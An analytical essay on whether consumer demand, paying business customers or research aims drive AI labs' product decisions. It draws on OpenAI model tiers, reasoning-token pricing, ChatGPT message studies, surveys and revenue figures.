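# Whether consumer demand or frontier capability drives product choices in AI development

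## Two kinds of demand and how to tell which one a product serves

The best-known AI products from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are chat assistants, which hundreds of millions of people use to find a recipe, draft an email or settle a small question. Mass demand is what the ordinary users of these assistants want, whether or not they pay. The same companies also spend heavily on frontier capability, which is what only the strongest current models can do, such as proving difficult theorems or running a software project for hours without supervision. A model can get better at theorems without getting better at recipes, which raises the question of whether mass demand or frontier capability decides what the companies build.

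Two OpenAI announcements, four weeks apart, show how different the two kinds of demand can be. In August, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that one billion people use the assistant each week. Its main example was a question about whether someone could cycle across San Francisco after work without getting soaked. The older model had answered with temperatures, fog and a surf warning, while the new one said it would stay dry and suggested a light layer against the wind. In September, *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for OpenAI's next flagship model, reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. It also announced a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart (the previous record was 240), and good results on computer tasks that took the model about 40 minutes each. These advances are of little use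 to someone asking about the weather for a bike ride. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that chat as a product is "not necessarily aligned with more intelligent models", because people who use it in place of a search engine may not notice the difference.

### From one model to several products

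A lab starts with a very large training run. The run for GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The lab then makes versions that differ in size and behavior and sells them in different ways.

In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 in three sizes. Sol was the strongest, Luna was the cheapest, and Terra was in between. Free users and subscribers to the entry-level Go plan got Luna by default, while Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol. Companies bought Business or Enterprise plans for their staff. Software developers used the API to send text to the model from their own programs, and paid by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. OpenAI also sold Codex for programming and ChatGPT Work for office tasks, both of which are agents that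 carry out a job in many steps.

Products can use different versions of a model under the same name. OpenAI tuned one version of Sol for everyday conversation and offered it only in the chat window, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the existing version. The company had already found, within a single generation, that the two kinds of user wanted somewhat different things. With Astra, the difference was more in the marketing. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for developers, recommends the model for "the most demanding work", while a later page for companies, also titled *GPT‑6 Astra*, presents it as "built for all the work businesses need to get done".

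### Why a reasoning model costs more per answer

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. It does this by generating text one token at a time, and each token takes computation and time. According to OpenAI's developer guide, each answer uses anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of hidden reasoning tokens. API customers never see these tokens, but OpenAI bills for them at the same rate as the visible answer. Developers can set the reasoning effort on a scale that runs, depending on the model, from "none" to "max", though Astra does not accept "none". OpenAI suggests no reasoning for voice and quick lookups, and the upper settings for security reviews and long research.

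According to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer count as about 3,300 tokens of output. OpenAI's *Pricing* listed Astra's output at $50 per million tokens and GPT-5.6 Luna's at $1.20. That output would cost about 16.5 cents on Astra, including 1.5 cents for the answer the user reads. A 300-token answer from Luna with no reasoning would cost less than a twentieth of a cent, or about 460 times less. If a billion people each asked one question a week, the weekly bill would be $165 million with Astra and $360,000 with Luna. These are list prices, which include any margin OpenAI takes, and they leave out the cost of reading the question. The gap is still wide enough to explain why no company gives its strongest reasoning to everyone for every question.

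The user also waits roughly eleven times longer in this example, if the model writes at a steady pace. The delay is a nuisance to someone asking about the weather but hardly matters to someone who has handed over an afternoon's work.

Inference compute is the computation a lab uses to answer users, rather than to train models or run experiments. In the short run, all three share the same stock of chips. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to prune its projects. Most conflicts between the two demands result from this shortage.

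### Three explanations

Mass demand is one explanation for product choices. A huge audience brings subscriptions and possibly advertising. It also supplies user signals (clicks, ratings and choices between two answers) that a lab can use to measure or train a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the commercial case in March 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Asked whether a site with a billion daily users or the best model would be worth more in five years, Altman chose the site because he expected all but the very best models to become cheap and interchangeable soon.

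The paying-minority explanation is that labs build for the few customers who spend the most. A firm that delegates long programming jobs can spend thousands of times as much as someone who asks for a recipe, so a lab might sensibly build for the firm and use free chat to attract paying customers. Altman also gave this view support in the same conversation, saying he was more excited by charging "a lot of money for a really great automated software engineer" than by making "some number of dimes" from advertising. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, objected that most people do not pay for productivity software, which may well be true, but the explanation requires only that a few do.

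According to the research-led explanation, a lab's own scientific aims and the investors who fund them come first, and products follow. The aim is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. OpenAI's early history fits this explanation well. Altman told Stratechery that the founders planned to publish papers and had no product in mind. In 2019 the company set up a for-profit arm and raised money from Microsoft because its research had turned out to need far more computation. It released ChatGPT three years later. Products still matter in this explanation, but as a means to the research aims. Altman recalled in an interview published by the venture capital firm a16z that many people had thought ChatGPT irrelevant to AGI, but he said it had helped OpenAI build better models, and Brockman called the billion users "an investment".

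AGI is hard to assess as a motive because nobody agrees where it begins. Altman said in 2025 that the term had become "almost completely devalued". Axios reported that at Astra's launch Brockman told reporters that, in his personal view, OpenAI had already reached AGI, and left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Almost any capable product counts as a step towards such a loosely defined goal, so the explanation is worth testing only if it is stated more narrowly. The table gives one reading of what each explanation predicts.

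| What an outsider can observe | Mass demand leads | A paying minority leads | Research aims lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The default model | The one ordinary users like best and return to | The cheapest that free users will accept, with better ones on paid plans | The one that frees most chips for research, or the newest, even if users prefer the old one |
| Who gets a new capability first | Everyone, or free users within weeks | Businesses and the dearest subscriptions | The lab's own staff, with customers much later |
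| The number managers watch | Weekly or daily active users | Revenue, and how much each customer spends | Progress on research goals |
| Where computation goes | Answering free users | Answering paying users | Training and experiments |
| What the lab holds back from sale | Slow, costly features that few would use | Very little that someone would pay for | Its strongest models, kept for internal work |

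Default models and release dates are public, but outsiders mostly have to use accounts and leaks to work out how a company divides its chips.

### Which decisions count as evidence

Most product decisions fit all three explanations, so they don't help us choose between them. For example, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July 2026. A company chasing a mass audience would do this because a cheap model makes unlimited free chat affordable. A company serving businesses would do it to win high-volume work, and one devoted to research would welcome any saving that freed up chips.

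Suppose an observer starts out thinking that mass demand and research aims are equally likely to drive a lab's decisions. A decision with a 90% chance under either explanation leaves those odds unchanged. A decision with a 60% chance under one and 20% under the other should move them to three to one, favoring the first. Decisions that shift the odds arise mainly when the two demands conflict, such as when chips run short and the lab must cut something, or when users like a model that its researchers consider inferior. Brockman wants such conflicts to disappear, and described the strategy to Stratechery as building "one AGI, one system, one unified stack" for home and work alike. The strategy may work, but the billion conversations and the next training run would still need the same chips.

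Even a release decision that seems to show which kind of demand a product serves can have another cause. Safety and politics can produce the same release order as a preference for rich customers, and the same gaps in what is for sale. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and a day later to Business customers and Pro subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month. The launch plan did not include free users. *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended GPT-6 to free users and Go subscribers in October, though this may not have been Astra, since the GPT-6 family also includes the cheap Luna. This order is consistent with putting the paying minority first, but OpenAI had also rated Astra at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and the version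 on sale refused to write working attacks on software flaws, which some customers would certainly have paid for. With the previous generation, OpenAI explained in a passage Willison quotes that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government.

What companies say about their motives is even weaker evidence. Altman's 2025 interview supports all three explanations, since he praised both the billion-user site and the expensive software engineer, and also said he had wanted to run an AGI research lab. Executives also remember the same decision differently. Brockman described the 2022 launch of ChatGPT as a way to test the infrastructure before the stronger GPT-4 came out; OpenAI had been paying some 200 people to try the product, and the public's enthusiasm was a surprise. Altman recalled noticing that developers enjoyed chatting with the model and that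 young people mostly communicate by text. Both may be right, but research drives the decision in Brockman's account and users drive it in Altman's. The company's stated mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is no better a guide, because OpenAI invoked it both for the price cut aimed at businesses and, a week later, for the improved free chat.

Statements like these are easy to make, and the speaker usually has customers, recruits or investors in mind. Remarks that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as Brockman's admission, in an interview to promote a smarter model, that chat users may not benefit from smarter models.

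### How frontier gains reach everyone else

The tests are also harder to apply because a cheap model can often do next year what only the strongest model can do this year. One way this happens is distillation, in which a lab trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The lab runs the strong model on a large set of questions and keeps the answers, often discarding those that fail a check. It then trains the small model to produce the same answers, or to match the probabilities that the strong model assigns to each possible next token. The lab pays for the strong model's long computations once, and afterwards the small model can answer many questions of the same kinds about as well at a low price, though it tends to fall behind on problems unlike those it trained on.

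OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier, at roughly 6% of the cost per task and nearly nine times the speed. OpenAI credits more efficient models, better use of its hardware and better software around the models. It does not mention distillation, so how much distillation contributed is unknown. A week after that post, OpenAI announced that Luna would become the default for free users, giving them performance close to that of the best models of mid-2025. Whatever led OpenAI to build its frontier models of that time therefore came at least a year before free users saw the result.

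## What people use ChatGPT for, according to message records and surveys

The most detailed public evidence of mass demand comes from OpenAI's records. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from about 1.1 million conversations by topic and purpose. They report that by July 2025 about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending 18 billion messages, or about 26 each. Most of the messages were unrelated to work, and fewer than one in twenty concerned programming.

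### How OpenAI labeled the messages

The sample covers the Free, Plus and Pro plans from May 2024 to June 2025. The researchers drew conversations at random and took one message from each. They excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, logged-out users, users who had told OpenAI not to train on their messages, and users who gave their age as under 18.

Software first removed names and other personal details from the messages, and no person read them. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then classified each message using up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation as context. Without that context, a message such as "10 more" could not be understood as a request for more cultural activities to do with teenagers. The model classified each message by whether it was likely to be part of someone's employment. For example, rewriting a complaint to the human resources department counted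 as work, but asking whether ice reduces pimples did not. The model also assigned each message to one of 24 kinds of request, which the researchers grouped into seven topics.

The researchers therefore could not be certain what any user was doing. A question about the programming language Python could come from a professional, a student or a hobbyist. Homework is not employment, so it should count as non-work under this wording. About a tenth of all messages asked for tutoring or teaching, so "non-work" includes a good deal of effort that is not leisure.

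To check the labels, the team compared the model's choices with those of human judges on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post with the same title as the paper, says the check covered only 149 conversations and the human judges often disagreed with each other. A test of that size would expose a very inaccurate classifier, but it could barely distinguish 85% accuracy from 90%. Such errors distort the levels more than the trends. If the model always mistakes some work messages for personal ones, the work share will be too low in every month, but a large fall in it will still be visible.

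### Why the work share fell while work use grew

In June 2024, ChatGPT users sent about 213 million work messages and 238 million non-work messages a day. A year later, they sent 716 million and 1,911 million. Work messages grew by a factor of 3.4 and non-work messages by a factor of 8, so the non-work share rose from 53% to about 73%.

Technical help (programming, mathematics and data analysis) shows the same pattern. Its share of messages fell from about 12% to about 5%, but total messages grew almost sixfold, so the number of technical help messages per day rose from roughly 54 million to roughly 130 million.

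The non-work share of messages could have risen because new users had different habits or because existing users changed theirs. Chatterji and colleagues separated the two by grouping users by sign-up date. Later groups sent a larger share of non-work messages, but the share also rose within every group, and the earliest users' share stayed close to the overall share. The researchers conclude that changing habits account for most of the shift. This matters for product decisions because even early adopters, who might seem the natural audience for advanced features, increasingly used ChatGPT for non-work purposes.

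Three topics made up nearly 80% of use. The largest, at about 29%, was practical guidance, or advice fitted to the person asking, such as a workout plan for someone's fitness level. Another was seeking information, which covers facts that are the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. The third was writing, and in two-thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarize text they supplied. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages over the whole period, mathematical calculation for 3%, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%.

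The labels record a message's topic, not its difficulty, so the 4.2% does not measure the share of users' questions that need frontier capability. A question about conflicting medicines falls under health advice and may be harder than a request for ten lines of code. Still, by 2025 ordinary models could easily handle most requests to fix the tone of an email or find a recipe.

### The figures to September 2026

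OpenAI has continued the count in a public dataset called Signals. The version released in October 2026 covers a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026 and includes the low-priced Go plan. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, analyzed all 24 of the dataset's spreadsheets. Over the 27 months, work-related messages fell from 51.6% of the total to 32.2%, and writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4%. Technical help fell from 13.5% to 4.6%, while images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. Practical guidance rose slightly, from 26.1% to 28.1%, and has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports that seeking information accounts for about one message in five, the same share as writing, and has grown less than earlier data indicated.

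The share of messages about work has fallen a long way in both the 2025 paper's series and OpenAI's restated series, but figures from the two can't safely be compared. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, explains that OpenAI enlarged the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and restated the earlier months. The paper had non-work messages at 53% in June 2024, while the restated series has them at 48.4% a month later. The difference between the paper's 27% work share for June 2025 and the restated series' 32.2% for September 2026 is therefore not evidence that the work share has risen.

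With a million messages, the random sampling error on a 32% share is less than a tenth of a percentage point. OpenAI also adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can tell whether a particular message is in the data, but this matters only for small groups, such as one topic in one US state. Any serious error in the global figures would have to come from the labels or from the people and products that OpenAI leaves out.

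The users have changed as well. People aged 18 to 24 sent 39.3% of messages in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026, while the share from people with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%. Use also varies by plan. In September 2026, about three-quarters of messages on the Free plan were non-work, compared with 57.6% on Go. Even at work, many users want something closer to advice than to a finished product. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that help with decisions was the most common work use among Americans on individual plans, at 21.6% of requests, while working with computers had fallen to 6.7%.

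### What the records leave out

Signals covers only accounts that individuals usually manage for themselves. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* says the dataset omits enterprise accounts and the programming agent Codex, and "therefore likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says the dataset also omits education plans, and that Codex is likely drawing technical work towards coding agents.

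Part of the fall in technical help may come from programmers moving to other tools. A programmer who used to paste code into the chat window and now gives the whole job to Codex no longer appears in the data, despite using AI more. Chatterji and colleagues suggested in 2025 that programming was moving to coding agents and to software that calls OpenAI's models directly. Some of the people who moved have ordinary Plus subscriptions, so the data miss some use by individuals as well as by companies.

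Use of the omitted products looks quite different. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes a study of people on ChatGPT's business plans by OpenAI's economists. Between April and November 2026, weekly requests to frontier models per active user rose 3.5 times, while all requests rose 1.4 times. Frontier models' share of business requests was therefore about two and a half times as large at the end of the period as at the beginning. Use of other companies' assistants can differ too. Chatterji and colleagues cite a finding that 33% of work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned programming.

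Excluding some users of the consumer plans could also bias the results. People who handle confidential material have a good reason to opt out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, which removes them from the sample. If they use ChatGPT for work more than most people do, the reported share of work use is too low. The sample also excludes teenagers, who would probably raise the share of homework.

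### What people tell pollsters

In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI polled American adults with Blue Rose Research and asked those who had used AI in the past week what they had used it for. Of these, 58% had looked up information and 32% had wanted help with writing (*The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, 2025). The table shows the poll results alongside the shares of messages from the 2025 paper and from Signals.

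| Use | American AI users who did this in the past week, late 2025 | ChatGPT messages, mid-2025 | ChatGPT messages, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up information | 58% | 24% | about 20% |
| Writing | 32% | 24% | 21.4% |
| Advice or practical guidance | 30% | 29% | 28.1% |
| Technical tasks | 18% | about 5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 17% | just over 7% | 8.8% |

Poll respondents could name several uses, so the poll's percentages add up to more than 100%. Looking things up, writing and advice are the top uses in both the poll and the message records. The largest proportional difference is in technical tasks, which 18% of users had done in a given week but which make up only about 5% of ChatGPT messages. Demand for technical help is therefore more widespread than the message count suggests, although nothing in the poll indicates that these tasks were hard.

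The poll also found that 36% of AI users had used it to help with their work, while only about 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot. Epoch AI infers that many workers use free accounts or pay for their own. That is probably right, but another 18% did not know whether they had access, and if all of them did, the gap would close. To the extent that Epoch AI is right, ordinary users and business users are hard to separate, because someone who drafts a sales report on a free account is also part of mass demand.

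Other surveys cover only employees. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly, according to a two-year study by the polling company Gallup and two other organizations. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, which matches two of the three big topics in the message records. Most of them report no change in how much mental effort their work takes.

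Another survey, the GenAI Adoption Tracker, found that 45.2% of employed adults under 65 used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% six months earlier (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). Yet AI accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours. If users work about as long as everyone else, that comes to 14% of their hours, or between five and six hours of a 40-hour week. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, found that people who use AI at work are more likely to hold good jobs already.

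### Why records and surveys disagree

Information may lead the poll while practical guidance leads the message count because the poll counts people and the records count messages. Suppose ten people each look up one fact in a week, and two of them also start 15 conversations each about training for a race. In a poll, all ten would report looking something up and two would mention advice, but advice would make up 30 of the 40 conversations in the records. Epoch AI suggests a related cause, that people who ask for advice send more follow-up questions. This can be only part of the explanation, because Chatterji and colleagues took a single message from each conversation, which limits the extra weight of long ones.

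Survey answers also depend on what people remember, and the wording of a question can affect that. In November 2025, 38.9% of registered voters told Blue Rose that they used AI tools at least once or twice a week. In Epoch AI's poll, however, 59.8% of men and 54.4% of women had used at least one AI tool in the past week. Some of them may not usually use AI every week, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Epoch AI's poll asked about particular services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and the names may well have reminded people of uses they had forgotten or tools they had not thought of as AI.

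Deciding what counts as using AI is getting harder because Google has built its Gemini models into Search, and Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. A person who reads an AI-written answer in Google may tell a pollster that they used AI, or may think of it as googling. OpenAI has no record of that use. Epoch AI notes that Meta's reported billion monthly users could include many who opened the assistant by accident.

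The choice of sample can greatly change the results. In 2024 the *Washington Post* sorted 458 messages from WildChat, the public collection on which OpenAI later tested its classifiers. According to Willison (2024), 21% were creative writing and roleplay, 18% homework, 15% work and 7% programming. In OpenAI's much larger sample, games and roleplay made up 0.4%, and fiction was only one of five kinds of writing. The categories differ, but WildChat's users had also chosen an unusual service, a third-party chatbot that would publish their conversations for research. A widely read 2025 ranking put therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues point out that it drew on online articles and posts from sites such as Reddit and Quora, where people are more likely to write about emotional support from a chatbot than about routine tasks such as converting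 units.

OpenAI's records avoid most of these problems, but outsiders have to trust the company that keeps them. Six of the paper's seven authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, three of them alongside a university. The team published most of its instructions to the classifiers, along with labels for 100,000 WildChat messages, so others can test the method, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the study on the real conversations. The low figure for companionship is convenient for a company that presents its product as useful. The low figure for programming deserves a little more trust because it was less convenient for OpenAI, which was trying to sell coding tools at the time.

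OpenAI's summaries of ChatGPT use call for more caution than the underlying data. The 2025 paper found that use shifted toward asking questions and away from having tasks done. Asking and doing were about equal in July 2024, but a year later asking made up 51.6% of messages and doing 34.6%. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) suggests the opposite shift in its title, but its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT to produce something at work as outside it, which doesn't show a change over time.

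### Whether current use shows what people would want next

Message records show what people asked for at the price, speed and quality available at the time, so they can understate demand for a better product. Images are the clearest example. In July 2024, images and other media made up 2% of messages. Use spiked in April 2025 after OpenAI released a better image generator that spring, then settled well above its old level once the novelty wore off. Another image model followed in April 2026, and by September the share was more than four times its July 2024 level.

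Image generation is a limited guide to frontier capability in general. Anyone can easily see that one picture is better than another, and people wanted pictures long before computers could make them. By contrast, few users can tell whether a proof is correct, and fewer need a theorem proved. Long unsupervised work falls somewhere in between, because most people have chores they would gladly hand over but would have to trust the software first.

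Some evidence suggests that people discover uses for ChatGPT slowly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The rise in messages is better evidence of a lasting habit than the number of kinds of task, which includes every kind a person has ever tried and so can never fall. However, OpenAI does not explain how it accounted for people who stopped using the product.

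Chatterji and colleagues also found that use per person grew within every sign-up group. They attribute the growth both to better models and to users gradually finding new uses for the models they already had, but their data can't separate the two. The difference is central to what drives product choices. If better models caused the growth, frontier research creates mass demand, and a lab that wants more users has a reason to fund it. If people were mostly learning what an older model could already do, a clearer menu and a few good suggestions might have achieved as much for far less money. OpenAI, unlike outside researchers, could find out by giving a better model to a random half of its users and comparing use between the two halves.

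The OpenAI study of business users comes closest to public evidence on this point. It compared 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and sales. Departments tended to move more of their requests to frontier models if GPT-5.6 had improved more at their tasks, as measured by a test of professional work called GDPval, but the correlation was only 0.34. With 19 departments, two unrelated quantities would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 15% of the time.

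Low use can also mean that people tried something and were disappointed. Chatterji and colleagues used a model to judge from each user's next message whether the last answer had satisfied them. Good reactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one for self-expression, which includes small talk, but by only 2.7 to one for technical help. Better models might therefore bring some technical users back. But dissatisfaction does not always keep people away. Images and other media had the lowest ratio, at 1.7 to one, yet their use grew several times over.

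Ordinary users may also benefit from frontier research that was not aimed at them. Epoch AI observes that models that score well on programming tests also tend to score well on tests of reasoning and finding information. If these scores rise together because they reflect one underlying ability, work on proving theorems will also improve answers to everyday questions. But the scores may rise together only because labs have been improving everything at once, in which case a lab short of chips will eventually have to choose between work on theorems and work on everyday questions.

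A company can always claim that people will want a capability once they have tried it, and records of past messages cannot disprove this. The claim can be tested once the company makes the capability free and easy to find. If people do want it, use should rise and remain higher after the first few weeks, as it did with images.

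## Counting users, messages, computation or money

ChatGPT looks like a product for recipes and emails if we count users or messages, but more like a tool for programmers and companies if we measure the text its models generate or the money customers pay. Who the main customer appears to be therefore depends on the measure, and each measure leaves something out.

### People and messages

A count of weekly users treats someone who asks one question on a Sunday the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day. It measures reach, which matters to advertisers, but it is a poor guide to how much people use the product or could pay for it. By late 2025, India had more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States, according to Epoch AI, but a $20 monthly subscription takes a much larger share of a typical income in India.

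In February 2026 the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued in *How will OpenAI compete?* that use of ChatGPT was "a mile wide but an inch deep". Only 5% of users paid, and OpenAI's own figures showed that 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Evans suggested that these people used ChatGPT "a couple of times a week at most". That doesn't follow, because someone who asked two questions every day would have sent 730 messages and still been among the 80%.

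Counting messages gives frequent users more weight, but a one-word thank-you counts as much as a request that starts hours of programming. A worker who gives an agent one long job each morning sends fewer messages than a colleague who chats with an AI about lunch plans. The share of messages about work can therefore fall while the share of computation spent on work rises.

### Tokens

Tokens come closer to measuring how much work the models do. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's prediction that people will buy intelligence "from us on a meter". But a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy wherever it is used, while a token of Astra's output costs about 40 times as much as a token of Luna's. Labs also generally charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads, and least for cached text, which the model has already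 processed and can reuse. An agent that rereads the same files all day can therefore use a huge number of tokens at a modest cost.

A product's share of use can differ depending on whether it is measured in tokens or money. A month after Anthropic launched its expensive Fable 5 model, the model accounted for 6% of Anthropic's tokens but 11% of spending on Anthropic, according to figures from the corporate spending platform Ramp that the investor Tunguz relays.

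A large token count also doesn't show that anyone got something useful. Oman Observer's *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article, quotes a professor of analytics who warns that a model may get stuck in a loop on a hopeless task. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like to stop counting tokens and have companies pay only for completed work. Buyer and seller would then have to agree on what counts as completed.

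### How much more the heaviest subscribers use

OpenAI has used token counts to argue that most people get far less out of ChatGPT than they could. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) calls the gap between what AI tools can do and how people typically use them a "capability overhang". To estimate this gap, OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens its models used for each active user. It compared only subscribers to the $20 Plus plan, who all had the same access to reasoning models. The subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message.

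There would be no gap per message if heavy users only sent more messages of the same kind, and about a sevenfold gap if they sent the usual number of messages but asked much harder questions. A threefold gap suggests that they both ask more often and ask for things that take the model longer.

If both figures describe the same people, dividing seven by three shows that heavy users send roughly twice as many messages as the median subscriber, or slightly more. But OpenAI doesn't explain whether it ranked subscribers only by total use or ranked them again by use per message. The two rankings could put different people at the 95th percentile, because one subscriber may send hundreds of quick questions and another a few very hard ones.

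The difference can be large. Suppose that the number of messages and the reasoning per message are unrelated, and that the logarithm of each follows a bell curve. If *m* is the 95th-percentile user's number of messages divided by the median user's, then:

(ln 7)² = (ln 3)² + (ln *m*)²

This gives an *m* of about 5, more than twice the answer from simple division. Multiplying the two 95th-percentile ratios, 5 and 3, gives 15, but the ratio for total use is only 7. The product is too high because few people are near the top of both rankings. If the two quantities are unrelated, only one subscriber in 400 is in the top 5% for both.

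OpenAI also reports that its average employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus subscriber. This compares an average with a median, and a few extreme users can raise an average a lot while barely changing a median, so some of the gap may come from the choice of statistic. People who build a product also have unusual reasons to use it.

Restricting the comparison to Plus makes it fairer, but it leaves out free users, who make up most of ChatGPT's audience. It also makes countries hard to compare. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, ahead of many richer countries. This may only mean that mainly the keenest users subscribe where $20 is a lot of money, a bias OpenAI acknowledges.

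### The gap between firms

OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (August 2026) introduces Enterprise Signals, a study that makes a similar comparison among OpenAI's enterprise customers. Each month OpenAI ranks these customers by output tokens per active user. It calls those between the 45th and 55th percentiles typical firms and the top tenth "frontier firms", although the ranking doesn't account for which models they use. The top tenth generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms in January and 8.3 times as many in June.

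OpenAI ranks firms anew each month, so the top tenth in June may include few of the firms that were there in January. The figures show that the gap between the most intensive users and the middle widened, but not that the early leaders pulled ahead. They also don't show how use changed at typical firms. If use per person at those firms doubled between January and June, it grew more than sixfold in the top tenth.

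Agents probably explain much of the change. By June, Codex generated 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT. Agents write far more text than chat assistants, so a firm that moves its programmers from chat to Codex can rise sharply in the ranking even if the amount of useful work rises much less.

Codex was also spreading beyond programmers. Its weekly users grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales after February, compared with fivefold in engineering. The announcement doesn't give the starting numbers, so the legal figure could be growth from ten users to 1,080 or from a thousand to 108,000.

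### Where OpenAI's revenue comes from

Revenue shows what customers value enough to pay for. By this measure, OpenAI's main customers changed in little more than a year. In July 2025, ChatGPT had 35 million consumer subscribers, who would pay $8.4 billion a year at $20 a month. OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $12 billion. Epoch AI concludes that consumer subscriptions supplied at least 70% of revenue, because some subscribers paid $200 a month for Pro, though discounts would lower the share.

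By the same numbers, OpenAI can have had at most about 1.7 million Pro subscribers. Each pays $2,160 a year more than a Plus subscriber, so any more would have pushed consumer revenue above the company's total revenue. If 2% of subscribers were on Pro, consumers accounted for about 83% of revenue.

About 700 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so these subscribers made up one in twenty users. Most of OpenAI's "consumer" revenue therefore came from a small minority of consumers, some of whom were paying for a tool they used at work.

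Brockman told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that by November 2026 most of OpenAI's revenue came from enterprise sales, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026). He also said that the enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). Total revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in that quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

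Together, these figures give a rough idea of the split and show that businesses supplied most of the growth. Total revenue must have been about $6.8 billion in the second quarter. If enterprise sales reached exactly half of the third quarter's $10 billion, they rose from $2.5 billion to $5 billion, while consumer revenue grew from $4.3 billion to $5 billion. If consumer revenue did not grow at all, enterprise sales rose from $3.2 billion to $6.4 billion, almost two-thirds of the total.

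Business revenue is also concentrated. Roytburg reports, from Ramp's data, that the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue. *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian, reports that in July 2026 the top 1% of businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI, while the median firm spent $11.95. Ramp's data cover only companies that use its platform, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of around 600 to one. The businesses that provide most of the revenue are therefore very different from the typical business, much as paying subscribers are different from the typical user.

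This concentration fits the idea that labs build for a paying minority, but revenue partly results from earlier product decisions. OpenAI's enterprise sales doubled after it put effort into products for companies, so the revenue mix of late 2026 can't by itself explain why OpenAI made that effort.

### What is left after computing costs

Revenue also doesn't show what each customer costs to serve. The security company Elisity pays a flat rate for 150 users, and its marketing chief told the *New York Times* that its spending would quadruple if it paid by the token. Even token prices may not match costs, because the labs are competing for market share before they go public.

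OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about $10.9 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), so it spent more than twice what it took in. That spending covers research and staff as well as answering users, so the loss doesn't show which customers pay enough to cover the computation they use.

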